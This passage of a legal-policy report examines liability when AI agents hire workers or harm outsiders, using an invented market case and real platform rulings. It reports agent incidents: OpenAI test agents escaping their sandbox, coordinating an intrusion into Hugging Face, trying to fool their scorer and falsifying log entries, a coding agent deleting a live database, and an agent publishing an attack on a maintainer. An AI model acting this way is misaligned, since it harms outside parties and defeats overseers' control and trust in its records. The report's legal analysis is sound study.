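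Apparent agency can help claimants who cannot show what a company did wrong, because it depends on what they had reason to believe. But in the impostor case, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the apparent agency claims because the attacker was not acting within the scope of the job he appeared to have. The argument would also do little to help the visitor to the market, who had probably never heard of the platform or the firm. If the two workers seemed to be acting for anyone, it was Ana, whose name may have been on the posters.

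A private arbitrator decided the case most similar to the poisoning. Emily Normandin-Parker, aged 23, was riding home with a friend in an Uber in southern California in 2023 when the friend vomited. The driver stopped between a ramp and the freeway and argued with the friend outside the car, and passing traffic killed Normandin-Parker. He drove off, pulled over at the next exit and called Uber about a cleaning fee.

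Uber's terms require arbitration, so a retired judge, Richard Stone, heard the claim by the parents of a woman who was killed. In an award that became public in September 2026, he held Uber and the driver jointly responsible for paying each parent $20 million. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) reports that Uber had described itself as a technology platform that connects riders with "independent third-party drivers". Stone rejected this description. He also rejected the idea that Uber escapes liability because California's Proposition 22 lets it treat drivers as contractors. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Ordered to Pay $40 Million to Parents of Woman Killed*, calls the case a test of the law's limits.

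Stone's reasoning is plausible, since Proposition 22 describes the relationship between a driver and the company and need not settle what the company owes a passenger. Uber thinks he was wrong, and an arbitrator's decision binds nobody else. The case resembles the market in that an avoidable choice of location put someone in danger. But the driver knew he was leaving two drunk women beside a freeway, whereas neither of Ana's workers knew about the other's task.

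### Amazon and goods from sellers nobody can reach

The visitor's lawyer would also want to know where the generator came from. Sellers of defective products are strictly liable in most American states, so a victim does not have to prove that the seller was careless. This helps if the seller can pay, but an AI agent may buy from whichever stranger offers the best price on an online marketplace. The marketplace will then say that it only connected the buyer and the seller.

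Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from E-Life, a name used by a Hong Kong company. The battery exploded several months later and burned her badly. The Hong Kong company never appeared in court. Amazon had stored the battery, taken her payment and shipped the battery in Amazon packaging. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable.

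The judges noted that Amazon controlled the conditions of the sale, charged substantial fees and made the seller communicate with customers through Amazon. The UK Supreme Court relied on similar facts against Uber, which had restricted communication between drivers and passengers. In *Loomis v. Amazon.com* (2021), another California court extended the rule to a hoverboard that caught fire, even though the seller had shipped it directly to the buyer and Amazon had never handled it.

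The Texas Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021). A family had bought a television remote through Amazon from a seller that used the name Hu Xi Jie. Their small daughter swallowed its battery, which permanently damaged her oesophagus. Amazon had stored and delivered the remote but never owned it. The court held that under the Texas statute only a business that gives up title to a product, meaning ownership, can be its seller.

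The California judges were developing case law and asked whether liability would protect consumers and encourage safer products, while the Texas judges were interpreting a statute. The Texas rule is easier to apply and lets marketplaces know in advance what they are liable for. But it leaves a victim without compensation if the owner of the goods has disappeared, and a marketplace can avoid liability under it by never taking title.

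If the generator was defective, the visitor could probably sue the marketplace in California but not in Texas. The firm would be harder to hold liable in either state, because its software chose and paid for the generator as a buyer acting for Ana, and buyers are not strictly liable for defects in what they buy. The EU's new Product Liability Directive can also make some online marketplaces liable.

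The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has sided with the Californian view. In July 2024 it decided unanimously that Amazon is a "distributor" of other sellers' goods that it stores and ships. Amazon had argued that it was a logistics provider, like a delivery company. The case covered more than 400,000 items, including hairdryers without protection against electric shock and carbon monoxide detectors that failed to detect the gas. A distributor must help to recall dangerous goods, but the finding does not entitle anyone to damages. Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn the resulting order.

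### How well the "we only connect people" defence has worked

Platforms' strongest argument is that nobody could run a marketplace if they were liable for everything its users do. A newspaper is not liable when a plumber who advertised in it does careless work. A platform that checked every worker and every job would have to charge far more, and many small jobs would disappear. Customers can also read reviews and choose for themselves. This is a reasonable defence for a noticeboard, and the EU accepted it when it excluded noticeboards from the Platform Work Directive.

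The EU's Court of Justice has rejected one platform's defence that it was only an intermediary and accepted another's. In 2017 it held that Uber provides a transport service, partly because Uber had decisive influence over the conditions under which drivers worked and set the maximum fare. In 2019 it held that Airbnb, which lists short-term rentals, provides an information service, partly because hosts set their own rents and people could rent rooms without Airbnb. In *Aslam*, Uber compared itself to platforms that act as booking agents for hotels, but the UK judges did not think the comparison helped its case.

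Who set the price is the clearest difference between the cases that Uber lost and the one that Airbnb won, but American courts have not treated it as decisive. Sellers on Amazon usually set their own prices, but Bolger still won her case against Amazon. In *Jane Doe No. 1*, Uber set the fare and won, because the attacker was outside its system. A company's control over what went wrong seems to matter more than its general control.

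### When the customer is an AI agent

RentAHuman, the website where an agent asked for a cold Pepsi in Barcelona, lets agents post jobs directly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. Krook found jobs such as photographing something, attending a meeting, tasting a food product and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti. Workers can also advertise that they are looking for work. Many payments are in cryptocurrency, which can make the customer harder to trace.

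An agent can also use an ordinary platform such as Fiverr or Upwork if its user supplies card details and a login. Which account it uses could matter a good deal in court. If the agent logged in as Ana, the platform's records would list her as the customer of both workers, although she never saw either job. If the firm used one account for all its users, the records would list the firm as the customer, and the firm would find it harder to deny that it had hired anyone.

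If the platform at Ana's market let its customers set their own prices, the five kinds of control that the court relied on in *Aslam* would be divided between the platform and those customers.

| Type of control | Uber's drivers | Ana's two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Uber sets the fare | The firm's software offers a price, and Ana pays it |
| Contract terms | Uber imposes them | The platform imposes general terms, and the software adds instructions for the job |
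| Refusing work | Uber logs drivers off for ten minutes | A worker can ignore the offer |
| Quality | Uber can drop drivers with low ratings | The platform keeps the ratings, and the software decides whether to pay |
| Contact with customers | Uber restricts it | Messages pass through the platform to software, and nobody introduces the workers to Ana or to each other |

The platform has less control than Uber over each job, but its power over the workers lasts longer, since a bad rating there could keep them from getting future work. A court would struggle to hold the platform responsible for a layout it never saw. Ana has the right to decide but rarely uses it. The remaining candidate for responsibility is the firm, whose software did a manager's work and whose income may grow with the takings.

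The firm's service went ahead with the layout without showing it to Ana, which weakens an otherwise good argument that the firm is not liable. The firm can say that Uber made rules for its own business, while the firm's software acted on Ana's instructions, and she could have asked for the site plan or cancelled the market. It can also say that nobody holds the maker of a spreadsheet liable for a bad budget. This argument would be convincing if Ana had reviewed and approved the layout.

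Platforms that lose a case over their control of workers can often give up some of that control. Uber could let its drivers set fares, and Proposition 22 rewards companies that let drivers choose their hours. The firm can give up less, because Ana is paying it to make these decisions for her, but it could take precautions. RentAHuman's customers ask for photographs, and an agent could have paid somebody a few dollars to photograph the finished stalls. Krook notes that agents can use the senses of the people they hire, for example by asking whether food smells bad before a courier delivers it. A worker could not have smelled carbon monoxide, but a photograph would have shown a running generator under a canopy. A claimant's lawyer could argue that any reasonable operator would have asked for a photograph.

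Neither worker seems to have been careless, so who employed them matters little to the visitor. It would matter a good deal if the fumes had also poisoned the worker who hung the canopy. California's workers' compensation system pays injured employees regardless of fault, and the *Dynamex* test now determines who counts as an employee for that purpose. If Ana was the employer and had no insurance, the worker could claim from a state fund for employees of uninsured businesses, but the visitor could not, despite breathing the same fumes.

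## Incidents involving AI agents and the lawsuits that followed

Ana's market is invented, but AI agents have already harmed outsiders. In the best-documented case, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two lawsuits over the intrusion are pending in a court in San Francisco.

These incidents are a poor sample. Most came to light because a developer searched its own records or a victim had an odd story, and no judge has tested the facts. They still show how a victim learns who was behind an agent, which the visitor poisoned at the market also needs to know.

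### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not name an owner for the agents.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of the safeguards used in its public products switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped from their isolated test environment by exploiting flaws in software that OpenAI ran for them. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an exercise from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these exercises began leaving messages for one another.

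METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI's offices with a colleague from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that started with the coordinator.

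The 700 agents looked a lot like a short-lived network, since they formed a group for one purpose, divided the work and broke up when the test runs ended. But OpenAI ran all of them, so nobody has to prove a joint venture or a partnership to find a defendant, and OpenAI has a registered address and the money to pay. If the agents had belonged to 700 different users, Hugging Face would have faced the problems the visitor has with the second agent's operator, many times over.

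### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal alert flagged unusual activity. OpenAI linked that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

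Accounts differ over who deserves credit for discovering the attack. OpenAI stresses its own alert, while California's attorney general, who is suing the company, alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs what happened from a conference talk by OpenAI staff. They had asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in their investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Both accounts can be partly right, since the alert started the investigation and the conversation with Hugging Face helped connect it to the attack.

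OpenAI had earlier warnings. It acknowledges in its technical report that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

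These warnings would be the core of a negligence claim. People at OpenAI could have stopped these tests at least twice, on dates the company has published, so Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise here. The case instead illustrates the many-hands problem within the company. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the importance of the agents' messages, though colleagues had seen them weeks before.

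### Why the published numbers differ

Published durations of the incident range from two to six days because they measure different things. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its wording on this point. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only about two and a half.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the shorter figure, which fits OpenAI's dates for the compromise, 11 to 13 July. The six-day period in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) probably reflects the window METR studied, 7 to 13 July.

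In its complaint, California writes that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's press release from the same day, calls these "at least 80 cyber incidents". Losing control of an agent in a test does not always mean that it attacked anyone, and the state has not published a list of the incidents.

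OpenAI and the METR team also differ in emphasis on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says a main reason was to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could already generate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI also describes this motive, but says the effort was pointless because its scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to defeat. Either way, no human wanted Hugging Face's data, which will matter for any claim that depends on knowledge.

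### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

Hugging Face has not sued, though it has the most obvious case. California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, lets the owner of a hacked computer claim its losses. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for the company's inaction, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). One may be that OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer.

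LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants treat a breach of almost any other law as an unfair business practice. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the anti-hacking law, and also that it is unfair for a company to make outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. LASST points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack. This argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the Supreme Court of California held that a doctors' association could sue an insurer because its staff had diverted time to respond to the insurer's policy, as long as they were not simply preparing for litigation. OpenAI could still argue that LASST's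 staff did not divert any time, because LASST exists to explain AI incidents to the public.

Knowledge is the harder question, because the anti-hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a computer without permission. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the access either with actual knowledge or through wilful blindness. The May and June warnings help LASST's case, since staff knew that agents were getting online. But staff did not learn of the Hugging Face attack until a week later, and advising that a test could continue looks more like carelessness than wilful blindness.

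LASST might also try to add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed this against a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. Other courts have been reluctant to follow it where an offence requires a particular intention. Even if a court allowed it here, no employee knew the missing fact, that the agents had reached Hugging Face. Some of the agents' reasoning recorded that the attack was out of scope, but that is no easier to treat as the company's knowledge than an unread alert about handbags.

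LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without permission, directly or through its agents. It seeks no damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not allow private claimants to recover. The word "knowingly" could weaken the order, since OpenAI says it did not know about the access in July. LASST also asks for a broader ban on unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, and that ban might cover the decision to run the tests.

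An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the incident was serious. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. This appears to be the first suit by a US state over the incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, and on 28 September asked a judge to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

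Bonta has two advantages over LASST. The state does not have to show that it lost money, and its case does not rely on anyone knowing about the attack in advance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested its models under strict control, and that the tests are a public nuisance, a legal term for a condition that harms or endangers a large part of a community.

Public nuisance law originally covered problems such as blocked roads and foul smells, but some states have extended it to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend the law to opioid marketing. The California precedent helps Bonta because he alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested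 them anyway. But OpenAI can respond that it has fixed the fault, whereas the lead paint was still on people's walls.

The state replies that the danger continues. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that store health information. Bonta also cites an OpenAI report from the autumn about internal agents that could suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

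*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the remedies the state wants: an injunction, an order to end the harm, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty would depend on what the judge counts as a violation. It would be $200,000 for the 80 losses of control, $1.75 million for the 700 agents, or about $44 million for the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded. Counting the people OpenAI misled could make it higher still. None of this money would go to Hugging Face as compensation.

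OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The fact that other labs have the same problem is no defence to a claim about what OpenAI told the public, but it may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits allege that the companies share the same unfair practices, so they do not need to prove that the companies acted together. All these cases are at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

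### California's ban on blaming the AI

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Negligence law sometimes excuses a careless person if a later, independent act by somebody else caused the harm. Without section 1714.46, OpenAI could have argued that its agents' decision to attack Hugging Face was such an act.

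A defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that its AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that others share the fault. For example, OpenAI could point to weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. The section also does not create a new claim, so LASST still has to prove every element of the law it accuses OpenAI of breaking, including knowledge.

Foreseeability is likely to cause the most argument. A developer might tell a jury that it could not have predicted what its agents did, which is very close to saying that they acted by themselves. Judges will have to decide when the first argument becomes the second. LASST also has a difficulty because the section refers to harm to the plaintiff. The agents harmed Hugging Face, and LASST's loss is the time it spent responding.

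At the market, Section 1714.46 would cover both Ana and the firm that runs her agent. Neither could blame the software for the layout, but the visitor would still have the main problem of proving that one of them was careless. Later bills in Congress would go further.

### Who can see the records

Lawsuits like these depend on the agents' logs, and the states moved early to secure them. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General led a coalition of states (15, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*) that demanded an explanation from OpenAI and asked it to preserve its evidence. Alabama, a member of the coalition, followed with a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

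A demand to preserve evidence has legal effect even before anyone sues. In American courts, people must generally keep relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a letter from 15 attorneys general makes it hard to deny expecting one. If a party destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable to that party.

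That rule does little to help the visitor, because a firm that routinely deletes its records before it hears that anyone is ill has not broken any duty to preserve them.

OpenAI may not share the records it has. Members of Congress have complained that it withheld logs and answers. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company on 30 September, and alleges in the complaint that it provided little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. Pusateri responded that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state can now demand documents as part of its lawsuit, so a judge may have to settle the dispute.

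OpenAI gave METR's researchers far more, about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It had invited them to investigate, and the agreement let it remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they chose some wording to keep companies willing to invite investigators, though they stand by their findings. The public therefore knows a good deal about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but much less about earlier months, which were outside the agreed scope.

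Forlini notes that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. A lawyer would want to see that prompt early, because what the company asked for bears directly on whether it could have foreseen the result.

Even full transcripts are imperfect evidence. The agents had tried to find ways to edit or delete their records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the METR team evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. The transcripts were also so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. A review at that price in the market case would cost as much as the visitor lost.

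### Victims who do not know there was an agent

Hugging Face knew that something had attacked it, but when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June, the government found out only months later, from an email. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents had entered their systems. These victims can name a defendant only because a large developer checked its own logs and told them. People who run agents on home computers have less reason to check, and nobody demands it of them, so incidents involving their agents are probably missing from the public record.

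### PocketOS: four companies and one deleted database

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, reported that a coding agent had deleted his company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, on one of Anthropic's Claude models. PocketOS hosted the database with Railway. While working on a routine problem, the agent had found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion command.

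Everyone involved could be identified, but it was hard to divide the blame. PocketOS had left a powerful key where the agent could find it. Anthropic's model generated the command, Cursor's safeguards did not stop it, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. Each company could argue that the harm also depended on the others' mistakes, as Ana's two workers could. Railway later recovered the data, which removed most of the loss that PocketOS could have claimed.

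The rental businesses are closer to the visitor's position because they had no say in which agent PocketOS used, though they did have a contract with PocketOS. They would probably struggle to win compensation from the other three companies, because American negligence law usually doesn't cover lost business unless there was also an injury or damage to property. The visitor would not face that obstacle because poisoning is an injury.

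When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. A language model can write a plausible explanation afterwards without reliable access to what led to the action, so a court should give far more weight to the log of commands than to this apparent confession.

### Scott Shambaugh and the anonymous operator

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting program Matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an AI agent because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for such work. The agent then researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

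The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. In the message that Shambaugh published, the operator called the agent a social experiment and denied having told it to write the article. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This would have made an investigation like METR's impossible.

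Shambaugh could have tried to find out through the courts who was behind the agent. American claimants can sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and then ask the judge to order a website to hand over that person's account records. California also named unknown defendants when it sued OpenAI together with "Does 1-100". To protect anonymous speech, California courts require someone suing over an insulting article to produce evidence for the claim before the courts will unmask the writer. Much of what the agent wrote was opinion, which is not defamatory, and the account records might lead only to a throwaway email address.

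A John Doe suit would be more useful to the visitor. Unlike Ms Cameron in England, the visitor could sue an unidentified defendant in California, naming the second agent's operator as a Doe and demanding the messages that the second agent exchanged with Ana's agent. No free-speech rule would block a claim about a poisoning. The firm is the obvious recipient for that demand, provided that it arrives before the firm deletes the messages.

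## Experiments and audits on tracing harm to a person

Even if the visitor's demand arrives in time and the firm hands over every message that Ana's agent and its sub-agents exchanged, somebody still has to read them and work out what went wrong. Since 2025, computer scientists have been measuring how well software can do this. Other researchers have tested how people instruct machines and whom they blame when a machine causes harm, and a few have checked what commercial agents disclose about themselves.

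### Finding the faulty agent in a log

Most of the log experiments use Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 logs from teams of AI agents that failed at a task. Experts read each log and marked the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. A method under test must identify from the log which agent made this error and at which step. Its score is the percentage of logs on which it matches the experts. Identifying the step is harder than identifying the agent, because one agent may act many times.

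The best scores in that first study were 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods with random guessing, which finds the right step in 4 per cent of the 58 longer logs and 19 per cent of the 126 shorter ones. On the shorter logs, the three methods from the first study did slightly worse than guessing, but other methods from 2025 did better, including one that found the right step in 44 per cent.

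Liao and colleagues' method works backwards from the wrong final answer. It reconstructs which steps used information from which earlier steps, picks at most four suspect steps, and has a language model judge whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also traces how information moved between steps, and summarises parts of a long log so that the model can examine it in pieces.

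In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried the simpler approach of asking commercial models to find the mistake. Anthropic's Opus 5 did about as well as the specialised methods on the longer logs. But judging by the percentages, the test seems to have used only 28 of those logs, so each one accounted for almost four percentage points of the score.

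| Who ran the test | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | All 184 Who&When logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | The 58 longer logs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | The 126 shorter logs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 | Longer logs, apparently 28 | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Step accuracy has more than tripled since the first study, and it may keep rising. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as they processed the logs. For one model, the classifier found the right step in 48 per cent of the shorter logs, while the model itself answered correctly in at most 14 per cent, however the researchers asked. Some of the weakness therefore lies in how models answer rather than in what they can work out.

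The best method still picks the wrong step in nearly half of the logs. American federal judges weigh a technique's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence based on it, so the method's results would be hard to use as proof. But they could save an investigator a lot of time by suggesting where to look.

Scores are much higher when researchers plant the mistake. For *Who&When Pro* (2026), researchers replayed successful runs up to a chosen point, inserted an error and let the agents continue, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. On 300 text logs from this collection, Deng and colleagues' method found the right step 80.3 per cent of the time. Simply showing a model the whole log worked about 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent on the original dataset. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the logs, because a planted error tends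 to stand out, so the higher scores may not apply to a case like Ana's market, where nobody planted an error.

Attribution also depends heavily on what the log contains. The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but leave out the instructions and context it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21 per cent of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete records. Using these records, their method found the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent, compared with 54 and 17 per cent when the inputs and system details were removed. Letting the method rerun the agents from a suspect step improved its accuracy in finding the right step by another three percentage points.

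Those figures depend on giving the method the correct answer to the task. A lawyer usually has the equivalent, and here everybody knows the generator should not have been under the canopy. The visitor's lawyer should therefore demand the prompts as well as the messages. The lawyer probably can't rerun the agents, because the software deleted them.

### When experts disagree about the mistake

The scoring assumes that each failure has one decisive error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by hiring three specialists, with between five and more than ten years of experience, to read 289 logs independently and mark as many mistaken steps as they liked. Of the steps marked as mistakes, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three specialists, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one.

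Much of this disagreement was reasonable. If an agent writes code to answer a question, one reader may think it should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong. In and colleagues conclude that poor scores on Who&When reflect the test more than the models. When they ran each model several times and ranked the steps by how often it picked them, the rankings resembled the specialists' far more than chance would predict. This is a fair criticism of the scoring, but it won't help a claimant, because each side in a lawsuit could find an honest expert who blames a different step.

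*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds a simpler pattern in 1,423 real runs on software, computer and science tasks, 885 of which failed. A long run typically goes wrong at one step, and every later step inherits the damage. Both findings may be right for the material they cover. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, which leaves less room for argument about where it broke than a research question that people can approach in several ways.

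Researchers also define the decisive error differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent is at fault because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checker, because the task could still have succeeded until the check failed. If two companies each ran one of those agents carelessly, a court could hold both liable for the same loss.

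Neither definition works well for the market. Moving either the generator or the canopy would have prevented the poisoning, so the earliest-mistake rule picks whichever instruction happened to go out first. Neither instruction was clearly a mistake. The fault may be that no person or software had the job of comparing them, and the log has no step for a check that never took place.

Even with a perfect method, the visitor would learn only that, say, the third sub-agent went wrong at its eleventh message. The visitor would still have to show that a person or company had chosen or supervised the software badly. Gabison and Xian add that how closely someone must supervise an agent depends on the context, and that users may be unable to detect a defect in an agent, let alone fix it. An agent's mistake is therefore weak evidence that Ana was careless.

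The entries that would settle that question would show whether the service offered Ana the site plan, whether she set a rule that no two pieces of equipment could go in the same spot, and whether an employee of the firm saw a warning. The experts who labelled these datasets marked agents' bad steps, and none of the scores measure whether a method can find a careless person.

### Instructions that leave room for cheating

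A log would at least preserve what Ana asked for, which matters most if she wanted something illegal. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people word such requests. In the basic experiment, participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

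Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report them, and instructed it by writing a rule for every possible roll, choosing example data to train it on, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A repeat with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language.

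| How people reported or instructed | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose example data | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | About 15% |
| Wrote instructions in ordinary language | About 75%, by their own account |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to most people's dislike of thinking of themselves as cheats. A vague instruction lets them profit without spelling out the lie. The figure for the dial probably exaggerates this, because the researchers counted anyone who moved it even one notch away from accuracy as a partial cheat. Some of those people may just have wanted a bit more money without thinking hard about how the machine would get it. The law faces much the same problem when someone wants a result from a machine and gives little thought to how it will get there.

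It is not obvious which of these results applies to AI agents. People instruct agents in ordinary language, and participants who did so were fairly honest, although outside raters judged 40 per cent of their instructions dishonest. But those instructions were about a die, and there are few ways to ask for a false roll. Telling an agent to fill the stalls "with whatever will sell" uses ordinary language to set a goal, so Ana's request looks more like the dial.

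This supports the worry that vague instructions will protect people who would not have ordered fakes outright. It helps a prosecutor much less in a particular case, because knowing that many people use vagueness as cover does not show that Ana did. Her request would have been the same if she had been thinking of scarves and candles.

The experiment also tested whether people and language models would carry out dishonest requests. Another 975 people were paid to follow the written instructions, and models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the same instructions. People did not request more cheating from machines than from humans. But when an instruction called for lying on every roll, about half of the humans refused, while the machines overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions specific to the task reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. These models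 are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

The law has always been able to count, to some extent, on people refusing to take part in wrongdoing. If Ana had asked a human assistant to buy counterfeit handbags, the assistant might have refused or told somebody. That safeguard is lost when software places the order, and the two hired workers cannot restore it because each has only a price list. Köbis and colleagues did not test this arrangement, since their human agents could see that they were being asked to lie.

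### How lay people divide the blame

If the visitor's case reached an American jury, the jurors would have to assign each party a percentage of the fault. Lay people seem quite willing to blame the software. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI and the user separately for blame on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45.

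A larger experiment varied how much the AI decided, and participants put more blame on whoever had decided on the hacking. When the user had ordered it, they rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the AI chose the method itself, they again blamed it more than the user. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out. Participants consistently treated the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when their actions were the same as in the earlier story. When the researchers added a developer to the story, participants treated the developer as a major cause too, and lowered their ratings for the user but not for the AI.

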